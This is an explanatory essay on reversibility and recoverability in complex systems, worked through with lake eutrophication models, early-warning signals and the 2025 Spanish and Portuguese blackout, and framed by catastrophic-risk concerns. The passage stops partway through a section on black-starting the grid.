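# Recoverability and Reversibility in Complex Systems and Their Bearing on Catastrophic and Existential Risk

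## What reversible and recoverable mean

A change to a system is reversible if returning its cause to the earlier level brings the system back to its earlier state. It is recoverable if some available path restores the function that people need within a stated time, whether or not that path retraces the damage. The two ideas matter most for complex systems, such as lakes, power grids, climates and economies, in which many parts interact strongly. Ecologists, climate scientists and engineers use them to distinguish temporary damage from lasting damage. They matter even more to scholars of catastrophic risk, many of whom argue that a permanent loss is far worse than a temporary one of the same initial size. These scholars reserve the term existential catastrophe for an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or another permanent loss, so deciding whether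 a disaster qualifies requires judging whether anything could undo it.

In everyday speech, "reversible" and "recoverable" mean nearly the same thing, and the two properties often occur together. But one can occur without the other, because reversibility is about the cause, while recoverability is about the result and the time available for reaching it.

| | Recoverable in the time available | Not recoverable in the time available |
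|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone opens a window in winter and the room cools. Closing the window warms it again within the hour. | A runner stops training for three months. Training again would bring the fitness back, but the race is on Saturday. |
| Irreversible | A ball breaks a window. Taking the ball away mends nothing, but a glazier fits a new pane the next day. | A fire burns the only print of a photograph, and the negative with it. Putting out the fire does not bring the picture back. |

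The runner's loss of fitness is fully reversible, but not by Saturday's race. The broken window is irreversible, but the room is warm and dry by the next evening because the glazier has restored the window's function by a different path. Whether each case counts as a recovery depends on the time available and the function that matters, as well as on the damage. If the organisers move the race to the autumn, the runner recovers in time. If the pane was medieval stained glass, the glazier has restored only the room's protection from the weather.

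Software engineers use "recoverability" in nearly this sense. *CQE-9117*, an entry in a list of quality characteristics from the American research organisation MITRE, defines it as how easily an entity returns to a desired state after unexpected situations, and lists replaceability under it. arc42, a template for documenting software, relates recoverability to how long an outage lasts. Under both definitions, the system recovers to a desired state, which need not be its earlier one.

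### The thermodynamic sense

Irreversibility became a scientific concept in nineteenth-century thermodynamics, the study of heat and work. The usual rough statement of the second law is that every system in thermal equilibrium has a quantity called entropy, which cannot decrease as long as the system exchanges no heat with its surroundings. The law's implications for irreversibility are less clear than its reputation suggests. *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Uffink, 2018) separates several meanings that physicists have given the word "irreversibility". One applies to processes that stray far from equilibrium along the way. Another, which Max Planck considered the essence of the law, is closer to what Uffink calls irrecoverability, meaning that no available process starts from the final state and completely restores the initial state.

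Planck's criterion applies to both the system and its surroundings. Suppose a process carries a system from state s₁ to s₂ and its surroundings from Z₁ to Z₂. The process is reversible if some other process carries the pair (s₂, Z₂) back to (s₁, Z₁). The return need not retrace the original steps. The physicist Percy Bridgman, quoted by Uffink, likewise wrote in 1941 that recovering the original situation is what matters and reversing the steps in detail is secondary.

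This is a much stricter standard than restoring a function. The glazier's new pane does not meet it, because a furnace burned fuel to make the glass and the heat has dispersed. But the second law still allows people to repair a window, a lake or a city with energy from elsewhere, because these systems are open, meaning that they exchange energy and matter with their surroundings. We therefore cannot use entropy to determine which of their losses are permanent.

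Uffink's distinction between three meanings of "possible" is more useful for questions of risk. A process may be allowed by a theory, available in the actual world, or available to us. Physicists generally regard the last meaning as a drawback because it makes a law of nature depend on human skill. Recoverability needs that meaning, though, because a return path that physics permits but nobody can build does not help the people who have suffered the loss.

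### Basins, tipping points and hysteresis

Ecologists usually illustrate reversibility and recoverability with a ball on a surface full of hollows. The ball's position represents the system's state, and each hollow is a basin of attraction, a set of states from which the system settles towards the same resting point. The ball rolls back after a small push, but a push over the rim sends it into the next hollow, where it stays.

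Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Principles for guiding future research on resilience and tipping points*, express the picture in equations. Suppose a state x changes at the rate f(x, p), where p is the forcing, the outside influence that drives the system. The system rests where f = 0. Near such a point, a small displacement changes in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the slope of f at that point. If λ is negative, the displacement dies away, and it does so faster the more negative λ is. The height of the surface is a function U with f = −dU/dx, so the curvature at the bottom of a hollow gives the speed of return, and the depth below the rim measures how large a shock the system can absorb. Yi and colleagues caution that many real systems, especially those with many variables, have no such surface, and that the ball is then only an aid to thought.

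A system can leave its hollow without a large push, because changes in the forcing also change the shape of the surface. As λ approaches zero, the hollow flattens and recovery slows. At zero, the resting point loses its stability or vanishes, which mathematicians call a bifurcation. A tipping point here means a level of forcing beyond which a change in the system sustains itself. Bifurcations and tipping points usually coincide, although Yi and colleagues note that a system may tip early if the forcing changes fast.

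Tipping often brings hysteresis, which means that the threshold for returning to a state differs from the threshold for leaving it. Grindrod (2026), in *Resilience, Tipping Points, and Hysteresis*, gives a simple example in which a fast variable x always settles where x − x³ − y = 0, while y changes slowly. We can treat y as a forcing under someone's control. At y = 0, the system can rest at x = 1 or x = −1. If it starts at x = 1 and y rises, x falls gradually to about 0.58. When y passes 0.385, that resting state disappears and x drops to about −1.15. Lowering y to 0.3 does not bring x back to the upper state, and even at y = 0, x is −1 instead of 1. The lower state disappears only when y falls below −0.385, and x then jumps to about 1.15.

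By the definition above, the drop was irreversible, because returning y to its starting value did not undo it. It was still recoverable for anyone able to push y below −0.385 and then let it rise again to zero. If no one can push y below −0.2, lowering y will not bring x back, and the only way to recover is to push x itself over the ridge between the two hollows. Grindrod calls the jump irreversible without this qualification, although in his own version of the example, where y depends on x instead of an operator, the state drops and jumps back in every cycle. His objection to the popular image of "tipping" is still fair, because the word suggests a seesaw, which tips back as soon as someone removes the extra weight, and systems with hysteresis do not behave like that.

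### Resilience and absorbing states

Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock or to return from it, and a system may be good at one and bad at the other. C. S. Holling's *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996) distinguishes the two. Engineering resilience is how strongly a system near a single resting state resists disturbance and how fast it returns to that state. Ecological resilience is the size of disturbance the system can absorb before different processes take control of it. On the surface with hollows, engineering resilience corresponds to the steepness near the bottom of a hollow, and ecological resilience to the distance to the rim.

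Holling's example is grazing in the semi-arid grasslands of east and south Africa. Wild herds grazed in intense bursts with pauses between them, which kept deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses growing beside more productive ones that drought kills. Ranchers then stocked cattle at a steady, moderate level. This always favored the productive grasses, so the land yielded more for a time but lost the plants that held its soil and water. A drought like those the grassland had once survived could then turn it into woody shrubs. Holling observes that engineering resilience may be high throughout such a decline. Even a slow return is an ambiguous warning. According to *Return times and resilience*, in the journal *Ecology and Society*, a system that returns quickly from small displacements can return very slowly from one that takes it close to the rim, and it does not return if pushed beyond the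 rim.

Resilience is also different from recoverability, because a bad state can be resilient too. Palma-Oliveira and Trump (2018), in *Resilience*, give the example of oxygen-depleted dead zones in the Pacific, which have their own basins of attraction and reinforce themselves unless disturbed. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, makes a similar argument about societies, saying that well-performing arrangements tend to be unstable, while corrupt administrations and autocracies perform badly and persist. He offers this as an abstract pattern and does not measure how common it is. Where it holds, recovery has to overcome the resilience of the new state.

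A state that persists may still not be permanent, because real systems undergo random shocks, and one of these may carry the ball back over the rim. An absorbing state is one that a system never leaves once it enters, and extinction is the standard example. In an invented case, a society has a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and a collapsed society has a 1 per cent chance of recovering each year. Over a very long run, the society spends about one year in eleven collapsed. If the chance of recovery is zero instead, collapse is absorbing, and the society has about a 37 per cent chance of having escaped it after 1,000 years and almost none after 10,000. A small chance of recovery, if it lasts, therefore leads to a different long-run future from no chance, even when the two look alike for a lifetime.

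### Structural recoverability

"Structural recoverability" has no settled definition. Here it means recoverability that comes from a system's stocks, spare parts, connections and knowledge rather than from luck. A hospital with its own generator, fuel and electrician can recover from repeated power cuts, while one that recovered because a lorry carrying a generator happened to be parked outside can't count on doing so again. One successful recovery is therefore weak evidence of structural recoverability unless we know what caused it.

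*Resistance, recovery, and resilience* contains the closest ecological counterpart to this idea. It defines an ecosystem's structure as the configuration of links among its biological, chemical, physical and social parts, and it distinguishes disturbances that affect short-term processes from those that alter the conditions under which the ecosystem develops. Palma-Oliveira and Trump draw a similar distinction. A forest fire destroys trees, but nutrients from the burned plants feed new growth, whereas a disturbance that removes the preconditions for regrowth allows a different system to develop.

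Network science supplies a precise but narrow definition. In *Reviving a failed network through microscopic interventions*, Sanhedrai, Gao and colleagues (2020) modelled networks in which each node's activity, such as the expression of a gene, fades by itself but is sustained by its neighbours. When they weakened all the links together, the activity of the whole network fell to zero at a critical point. Restoring the links did not revive it, because zero activity is stable at every link strength. Reviving the network required rebuilding the links far enough, then holding a single node at a fixed level of activity until the effect spread.

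Whether reignition can work depends on how the network is connected. In the gene model with an average link weight of 0.7, a sparse network stayed inactive however hard the researchers forced the chosen node. In a denser one the critical force was 1, so forcing at 0.9 failed and forcing at 1.1 restarted the network. Sanhedrai and colleagues call the sparse network structurally unrecoverable and the dense one structurally recoverable, whether or not anyone has enough force to restart it. The distinction between what the structure permits and what rescuers can supply also applies to other systems. The labels are harder to apply elsewhere, because a network that fails the one-node test might restart if someone forced a hundred nodes, and because the analysis mostly assumes that nodes support one another.

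*A complex network perspective on brain disease* (2025) applies this finding about repair to medical treatments such as brain stimulation. These treatments often aim to rebuild the healthy pattern of connections in the brain or, where that is impossible, to induce an equivalent one. Restoring the connections may be necessary but is generally not sufficient, because the brain's state depends on its history.

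### How researchers use the words

Scientists who call an environmental change irreversible usually do not define the term. For their review *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, published in *PNAS Nexus*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) screened the full text of 996 articles by natural scientists on environmental changes caused by humans. The words were key to the argument, rationale or results in 91 articles, and 68 of those (74.7 per cent) gave no definition. The search left out synonyms such as "recoverability", and the reviewers excluded research on coupled social and ecological systems, so the figure does not measure how carefully researchers write about recovery.

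Even explicit definitions of reversibility disagree. The climate scientist Tim Lenton, in a 2014 definition that the review reproduces, calls a tipping change reversible if the system regains its original state, abruptly or gradually, once the forcing is back below the tipping point. He adds that a change reversible in principle may not be reversible in practice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change instead judges reversibility by comparing the time natural recovery takes with the timescale of interest. A system that recovers over 5,000 years after the forcing returns below the tipping point is therefore reversible under Lenton's definition, but irreversible under the panel's if the timescale of interest is the next few centuries. Definitions of "tipping point" also differ. Lenton includes transitions slower than their cause, whereas *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*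 (2026) describes tipping points as sudden transitions.

Buhr and colleagues distinguish relative from categorical irreversibility. A change is relatively irreversible if it will not reverse on some timescale that matters to people, though it may do so later. It is categorically irreversible if it can never reverse, as with extinction. The categorical sense corresponds to an absorbing state, though the reviewers mention that proponents of de-extinction technology claim to be able to reverse even extinction. Much confusion comes from mixing up the two senses. Evidence that an ecosystem will not return within a century does not show that it never will, but a return in 50,000 years would not help people alive now.

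The review also found that "irreversible" both describes and evaluates. Philosophers call such concepts, like "cruel", "thick". In thermodynamics the word carries no judgement, but in environmental research it generally marks the new state as undesirable, and 27.5 per cent of the surveyed literature contained warnings or appeals to urgency. Sometimes it means only that reversal would cost too much. The underlying claims can still be true, but readers have to separate the prediction that something will not return from the judgement that its absence is bad and the decision that restoring it is not worth the cost.

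### Four questions for any claim of irreversibility

A claim that a loss is irreversible is incomplete without four details: what would return, to which baseline, by whose effort, and by when. They differ for lakes, power grids and societies, and many disputes about whether a loss is permanent are disputes about one of these details.

A forest may come back after a fire, although the individual trees will not. Ecologists have long asked of resilience "of what to what", a phrase that Yi and colleagues take up, and discussions of loss likewise need to specify what would recover. After an earthquake, that could be the buildings, the population, the trade that passed through the town or the way of life of its older residents. These recover at different speeds, and some do not recover at all.

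The baseline for judging recovery is also a choice. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) grades recoveries as worse than old, same as old, as good as new or better than new. Nearly every loss is permanent if recovery requires an exact copy of the past, but hardly any are if any functioning replacement counts. The baseline may also move, since most systems would have changed anyway. An economy could return to its level before the crisis and still be far below where it would otherwise have been. Schweitzer thinks transforming a system into something better is often more promising than trying to reconstruct past conditions.

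Recovery can depend on effort from outside the system, which is easy to overlook. In Schweitzer's example, an earthquake destroys a bridge and the authorities decide to rebuild it, so both the cause of the collapse and the work of recovery lie outside the bridge. Holling describes ecosystems that can return to their earlier state only through explicit management, and even then success is not assured. A change called "irreversible" because the system cannot recover naturally may therefore still be reversed with outside help. But past rescues from outside are little evidence about recovery from a disaster so widespread that no one outside it is left to help.

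Recoverability depends on both how long recovery takes and how soon it must happen to still matter. Two influential studies in the review by Buhr and colleagues distinguish a political horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The choice of horizon affects whose losses count. Ice may regrow on geological timescales, but species that died out in the meantime will not return. Schweitzer describes a typical pattern of fast breakdown and slow recovery. Slow recovery is dangerous because another shock may come before the system has regained its strength. If shocks arrive every ten years and full recovery takes thirty, the system never fully recovers, even though it could have recovered from any one of them.

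## Why a polluted lake may not clear when the pollution stops

Farm runoff and sewage carry phosphorus into lakes, where it feeds algae that turn clear water green. Ecologists call this enrichment eutrophication. Some lakes clear soon after the phosphorus stops arriving, but others stay murky for decades. Ecologists can fertilise a small lake and watch what happens, so they know more about this kind of damage and recovery than about most other kinds.

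In 1967, experts did not yet agree that phosphorus was to blame, and speakers at a symposium of the US National Academy of Sciences reached no consensus on which nutrients to control (Schindler et al., 2016). Researchers later split a Canadian lake in half. They added carbon and nitrogen to one side, and carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus to the other. From 1973 to 1980, algae grew modestly more on the first side and far more on the second, according to Macmillan's textbook figure *Adding phosphorus to half of a lake*. When the researchers stopped adding phosphorus in 1980, growth fell to about the level of an untreated lake, so the damage was reversible.

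Shagawa Lake in Minnesota did not respond so well. A treatment plant built in 1973 cut the phosphorus entering the lake from outside by 80 per cent. The lake still lacked oxygen in 1981 because its sediment was releasing phosphorus, according to Meyers's case summary for the Resilience Alliance, a research network.

### How the mud feeds the algae

Dead algae sink and rot, which uses up oxygen near the bottom. Mud without oxygen releases phosphorus it would otherwise hold, and the phosphorus feeds more algae. Warming may strengthen this loop. *Regime Shift in a Phytoplankton–Phosphorus Model* describes an argument that weaker and shorter winter mixing leaves deep water and sediment with less oxygen, which makes phosphorus release more likely.

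*Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes further feedback loops in shallow lakes. Rooted plants help keep the water clear by holding down the mud, taking up nutrients and sheltering the tiny animals that graze on algae. In murky water, too little light reaches the bottom for these plants to grow. Waves and feeding fish then stir up the bare mud, and the fish eat the unsheltered grazers. The clear state and the murky state therefore each help to maintain themselves.

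After a clean-up, nitrogen in shallow temperate lakes usually falls sooner than phosphorus, because microbes turn nitrogen into gas while the sediment keeps returning phosphorus to the water (Fu et al., 2026). Fu and colleagues followed Lake Wuli in China from 1998 to 2019, after a reduction in the nutrients flowing into it. Nitrogen fell markedly in both summer and winter, but phosphorus and algae fell significantly only in winter.

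### One equation and three kinds of lake

In *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999) classified lakes by how they respond to a cut in phosphorus inflow. A reversible lake recovers at once and in proportion to the cut. A hysteretic lake recovers only if the inflow stays extremely low for a time. An irreversible lake does not recover through cuts in inflow alone, though other treatments may work.

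A single equation can produce all three. In scaled form it is:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1+x²)

Here x is the phosphorus in the water and a is the inflow. The term bx is the phosphorus the water loses through the outlet and by settling, so b is the loss rate. The last term is recycling from the sediment, which is slight when x is small, reaches half its maximum at x = 1 and then levels off. The scaling expresses inflow and loss relative to the maximum rate of recycling, so a lake whose sediment releases phosphorus readily has a low b.

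The lake rests where inflow and recycling together equal the losses, which means a = bx − x²/(1+x²). The slope of a with respect to x is b − 2x/(1+x²)². The subtracted term is largest at x = 1/√3, where it equals 3√3/8, or about 0.65. When b is above this value, a always increases with x, so every inflow has exactly one resting level. The lake gets murkier as the inflow rises and returns through the same levels as the inflow falls.

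When b is below 0.65, the curve climbs, dips and climbs again. At some inflows, the lake then has three resting levels: a stable clear one, a stable murky one and an unstable one in between, which corresponds to the ridge between two hollows. Recovery depends on whether the murky level survives when the inflow is zero. With a = 0, the lake can always rest at x = 0, and any other resting level must satisfy b = x/(1+x²). The right-hand side peaks at 0.5, when x = 1. So a deep enough cut in inflow removes the murky level if b is between 0.5 and 0.65, but if b is below 0.5, the murky level persists even with no inflow.

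The lake has hysteresis when some inflows allow both a clear and a murky level, as in Grindrod's example. The range of these inflows shrinks to zero as b approaches 0.65.

### A clean-up that has to go further than the damage

In a lake with b = 0.52, the clear state disappears where the curve first stops climbing, at x ≈ 0.31 and a ≈ 0.074. The murky state disappears at the bottom of the dip, at x ≈ 0.96 and a ≈ 0.020. The table shows the settled phosphorus level for several inflows, first as the inflow rises slowly from zero and then as it falls slowly after the lake has turned murky.

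| Inflow a | Phosphorus x while the inflow rises | Phosphorus x while the inflow falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.31 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| 0.08 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

Suppose farms around the lake slowly raise the inflow from 0.01 to 0.07. The phosphorus in the water rises too, but the lake stays clear. When the inflow passes 0.074, the clear resting level vanishes and x climbs from about 0.31 to more than 1.4. The farmers then return to an inflow of 0.07, and x barely moves. At 0.05, the water has ten times as much phosphorus as it had at the same inflow when the inflow was rising. To clear the lake, the farmers have to cut the inflow below 0.020, a drop of nearly three quarters from 0.074, and hold it there until x falls to about 0.04. They can then let the inflow rise again, as long as it stays well below 0.074.

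With b slightly lower, at 0.48, the lake turns murky at a lower inflow, about 0.062. The bottom of the dip is now at a ≈ −0.020, which no clean-up can reach because the inflow cannot be negative. If the inflow stops completely, the nonzero resting levels satisfy 0.48 = x/(1+x²), which has two solutions, x = 0.75 and x ≈ 1.33. The lower one is the ridge, and the higher one is stable, so a lake that has turned murky stays there.

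The change in this lake is irreversible if people can control only the inflow, but they can still recover the lake if they can also raise b, the loss rate relative to recycling. Flushing the lake with clean water raises b by increasing the loss rate, and dredging or sealing the sediment raises it by reducing recycling. Raising b from 0.48 to 0.52 requires an increase of about 8 per cent in the loss rate or a similar fall in recycling. An inflow below 0.020 then clears the lake.

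The flushing that raises b can be temporary. With b = 0.52 and no inflow, phosphorus (x) takes a little over 22 units of model time to fall from 1.33 to 0.75, more than ten times as long as a small disturbance takes to fade in the same lake when it is clear. Once x is below 0.75, the lake continues to clear with no inflow even if flushing stops and b returns to 0.48. If flushing stops at x = 0.8, however, x climbs back to 1.33.

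Whether there is a practical way to restore a lake besides cutting pollution depends on the lake and the money available. A National Academies chapter on lake restoration describes more than 25 methods, which vary widely in cost and effectiveness. Methods that add chemicals to the water are too expensive for large lakes, so two lakes with the same b may have different prospects if one is a hundred times as large as the other.

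The value of b can also change. According to lecture slides from the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP), phosphorus accumulating in the mud weakens the clear state and strengthens the murky one. In the scaled equation, this amounts to a falling b. So while its water is still clear, a lake can change from one that a deep cut in inflow would rescue after it turned murky to one that would need treatment as well. The values of b in the two examples differ by only 0.04, so a manager would need very precise measurements to tell which kind of lake it is.

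### How long the mud takes

In the equation, the sediment is a source of phosphorus that never runs down. The model in *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) tracks phosphorus in the water and in the mud separately. The clear state disappears when inflow rises to about 1.00 gram of phosphorus per square metre of lake per year, and the murky state disappears when inflow falls to about 0.52. Cutting the inflow by about half therefore eventually brings the clear water back.

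In this model, stopping the inflow of phosphorus does reverse the damage, but recovery can take decades, perhaps too long to benefit the people who voted for the clean-up. Each year the mud loses only a thousandth of its phosphorus to permanent burial. In murky water it also releases about 2 per cent a year, but more than four fifths of the phosphorus leaving the water settles back into the mud instead of flowing out. Suppose a lake has settled into the murky state at an inflow of 1.00 and the inflow then stops entirely. With Batt and colleagues' values, the mud takes roughly half a century to lose enough phosphorus for the water to clear.

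Simulations of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin suggest a similar wait. The Center for Limnology's *Researchers Identify Five “Phases of Recovery” for a Nutrient Polluted Lake* reports that most improvements in the simulated lake's water quality lag behind the reduction in phosphorus for the first 40 to 50 years. The lake then improves more slowly until it reaches a new state with moderate nutrient loads. Few lakes have records long enough to test such a forecast.

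Some of the phosphorus is still in the surrounding farmland, which decades of fertiliser have enriched. Erosion carries that soil into the lake long after farmers change their methods, so a ban on new pollution would leave a large part of the inflow in place. Stephen Carpenter, who helped create the three-way classification, concluded that this kind of eutrophication is irreversible without substantial changes in soil management, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*. He added that restoring the water also requires new ways to remove phosphorus from over-enriched soils.

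### What early-warning signals can show

Because a lake that crosses a threshold may be hard to restore, it would help to know when one is near. The threshold is difficult to estimate directly because it varies between lakes and over time. Ecologists instead look for critical slowing down, in which a lake recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches the threshold. They rarely measure the recovery itself, and usually infer it from changes in autocorrelation and variance. When recovery is slow, the effects of each disturbance last into the next day, so successive measurements resemble each other more closely and autocorrelation rises. The effects also accumulate, which raises the variance.

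In the lake with b = 0.52, the signal grows as the inflow rises. A small displacement from the clear state shrinks at a rate of 0.48 per unit of time at an inflow of 0.01, 0.28 at 0.05 and 0.10 at 0.07. If small random disturbances of constant size hit the lake, the autocorrelation between measurements one unit of time apart is about 0.62, 0.76 and 0.91 at these three inflows. The variance at 0.07 is five times its value at 0.01, and most of that increase comes when the inflow is already near the level at which the clear state disappears.

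Pace and his colleagues tested whether such a signal comes early enough to act on. They used Peter Lake and Paul Lake in northern Michigan, which were one lake until researchers divided it with an earthen dike. Peter Lake covers 2.7 hectares and is almost 20 metres deep, and Paul Lake is a little smaller. Water flows from Paul Lake into Peter Lake, so fertiliser added to Peter Lake does not reach Paul Lake.

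*Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (Pace, Batt and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on three lakes. From 1 June 2015 the team added nitrogen and phosphorus to Peter Lake every day, including 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre, or about 80 grams for the whole lake. Paul Lake received no fertiliser, and a third lake received it throughout the experiment. The team had decided beforehand to stop fertilising Peter Lake if warning indicators crossed set limits, which happened on 29 June. The algal pigments, dissolved oxygen and pH in Peter Lake then fell quickly until they resembled those in Paul Lake. The third lake had a large bloom of cyanobacteria (blue-green algae). In a University of Virginia statement (2017), Pace said that the monitoring system had detected warnings more than two weeks before the bloom.

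This is good evidence that the indicators can prompt a useful decision in real time, but weaker evidence that the decision saved the lake from a lasting change. Peter Lake recovered when the fertiliser stopped, so the damage up to that point was reversible, and the mud had little time to accumulate phosphorus in four weeks of fertiliser. Batt and colleagues also note that the bloom resembles a different kind of threshold from the one in the phosphorus models. In models of competing algae and the animals that graze on them, extra nutrients can turn a steady state into repeated swings, a change called a Hopf bifurcation. Variance and autocorrelation rise before this change as well, so a manager cannot tell from a rising signal whether the change ahead would be hard to undo.

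The signal appears with more than one method of measurement. Batt and colleagues analysed readings that sensors in the two lakes took every five minutes, and found similar changes in autocorrelation over shorter and longer timescales. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found warnings in the differences between places in a fertilised lake before it bloomed, and none in an unfertilised one. Pace (2017), in *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss*, describes an experiment without fertiliser, in which researchers destabilised the food web by gradually adding largemouth bass, a predatory fish.

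But even when the driver is known, the outcome varies. *Measuring resilience and stability with dissolved oxygen and pH data* (2025) reviews experiments from five different years in which researchers added nutrients to whole lakes to promote blooms. Some additions produced large blooms and others produced none. Preventing a bloom can be just as uncertain. In 2024, Danny Szydlowski and Dat Ha dyed Peter Lake blue to deprive algae of light before adding fertiliser. The lake bloomed anyway, and the team suspected that repeated rain had flushed out the dye, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *In 2024, scientists dyed Peter Lake blue with Aquashade*.

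A warning is also useful only if the lake responds faster than it deteriorates. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested six indicators in a model of lake eutrophication to see whether any warned early enough to prevent the change. One based on rapid fluctuations gave the most advance notice, but the result depended on the system's inertia, meaning how fast it reacts to a change in management. Pace's team could stop the inflow in a day because they were adding the nutrients themselves. A government that has to persuade several thousand farmers cannot stop it that quickly, and the soil would keep releasing phosphorus even if the government succeeded. A sudden shock, such as a flood that washes in a large load of phosphorus, can also push a lake into the polluted state with no gradual change to detect beforehand. Pace said it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start than to rely on warnings.

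### Whether real lakes have thresholds

Many ecologists treat sudden change in a polluted lake as a textbook case of a tipping point. Allen and Twidwell (2018), in *Ecological Resilience*, use it to explain how phosphorus can rise for years with no apparent effect until the lake abruptly changes, and warn that reversing such a change can take much more effort than causing it. However, an equation with a threshold does not prove that lakes have one, and the field evidence supports the idea less strongly than its popularity suggests.

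Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. If lakes have two alternative states, those with the same nutrient concentration should fall into two groups, one with few algae and one with many. Averaging several years of data should make the groups clearer by removing the noise of individual summers. If lakes respond gradually, averaging should instead bring them closer to a single line relating algae to nutrients. Davidson and colleagues first confirmed on simulated data that their tests could distinguish the two patterns. The real lakes followed the gradual pattern, with no second group. Among the 99 lakes with enough data, phosphorus explained 70 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll, a measure of algae, in single years and 83 per cent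 in five-year averages.

Their other evidence is stronger evidence against the theory of alternative states in shallow lakes. Managers sometimes clear a lake by removing the fish that eat the grazers. Where nutrient levels remained high, the water usually turned murky again over five to ten years. Supporters of the theory once took the dramatic clearing as a sign that the lake had moved to its other stable state, but if it had, the water should have stayed clear.

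The doubts extend beyond this set of lakes. Davidson and colleagues cite a review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh water, very few of which met strict criteria. They also cite a large 2020 meta-analysis by Hillebrand and colleagues, in which ecosystems rarely showed detectable thresholds and most often changed progressively. An experiment that applies a few levels of pressure for a few seasons can easily miss a threshold, so rare detection does not prove that thresholds are rare. But because they are rarely detected, anyone who claims that a particular ecosystem has one needs evidence from that ecosystem.

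The Danish and American data are weaker evidence against the phosphorus model than they appear to be, because Davidson and colleagues compared algae with the phosphorus already in the water, while the model's hysteresis is between that phosphorus and the inflow. In the model, two lakes with b = 0.52 and an inflow of 0.05 can have different histories that leave one clear at x = 0.13 and the other murky at x = 1.31. If algae grow in proportion to phosphorus, both lakes fall on the same straight line in a plot of algae against phosphorus. Only a plot against inflow would show that the same inflow can go with either state. The study is therefore stronger evidence against Scheffer's account, in which plants and fish create two levels of algae at the same nutrient concentration, than against a threshold in the release of phosphorus from mud.

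The sample was also limited to lakes with a mean depth of less than three metres, so the results may not apply to deep lakes, where the mud and the water above it exchange phosphorus differently. According to the theory, two states are possible mainly at intermediate nutrient levels, and when Davidson and colleagues restricted the analysis to such a range, only 27 lakes had five-year averages. A sample that small could miss a small minority of lakes with two states. But these points show only that thresholds remain possible, and supporters of the theory still have to show that particular lakes have them.

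A lake can also recover slowly without having a threshold. Davidson and colleagues report that fish and underwater plants take 10 to 15 years to respond to changes in nutrients, and they expect changes in the sediment to take decades. For the first few years after a clean-up, a slow lake and a hysteretic one look the same. Eight years at Shagawa Lake were too few to distinguish them, and the summer phosphorus in Lake Wuli fits either explanation. A slow lake needs time and a sustained cut in nutrient inflow, whereas a hysteretic one may need a deeper cut. A hysteretic lake with b below 0.5 will stay murky until someone treats the mud or flushes the water.

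## Restarting a national power grid after a total blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost power. By seven the next morning, engineers had restored nearly all of the Spanish supply. Like a lake that stays murky, the grid did not recover when the cause of its collapse went away. However, grid operators had prepared a restoration procedure that took hours, while a lake may take decades to clear.

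ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout, and the panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, this was the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Excessive voltage caused it, rather than the more familiar shortage of power.

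### How the grid collapsed

Operators must keep voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, within limits. They do this largely by controlling reactive power, energy that moves back and forth along the lines in every cycle without doing useful work. Lines that carry little current tend to produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

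Shortly after noon, power and frequency began to swing across the grid, in two episodes that ended by 12:22. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and connecting extra lines. This left the Spanish lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. The Spanish operator also ordered another plant to start up to help control the voltage. According to the Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*, the plant needed an hour and a half to start, and the grid collapsed before it was ready.

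From 12:32, large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less and the voltage climbed further. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) then lists three large losses. Generation of 355 MW near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, followed by 727 MW near Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 MW in several provinces a second later. Each loss removed more absorption, which raised the voltage and triggered further losses. In all, Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a trade-press account of the final report.

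With so much generation gone, the frequency fell, and by 12:33:19 the Iberian generators were dropping out of step with the rest of Europe. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected two seconds later. The last link, a direct-current line still exporting power to France, stopped transmitting at 12:33:24.

Several safeguards failed to stop the cascade. Spain allowed its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, which left little or no margin. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand. Automatic schemes disconnected customers as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of power. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More spinning mass in the generators,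 which many commentators proposed, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with Europe.

The excess voltage disappeared when the grid collapsed, but the grid stayed down. The change was therefore irreversible in the sense used for the lake. It was still recoverable, through steps quite different from those that led to the collapse.

### Starting with no power

Most power stations cannot restart a grid after a total blackout, because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity before the station can generate any. A few can perform a black start, which means starting without outside power. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this, since a battery or small diesel generator can open the gates and the flowing water then turns the turbines.

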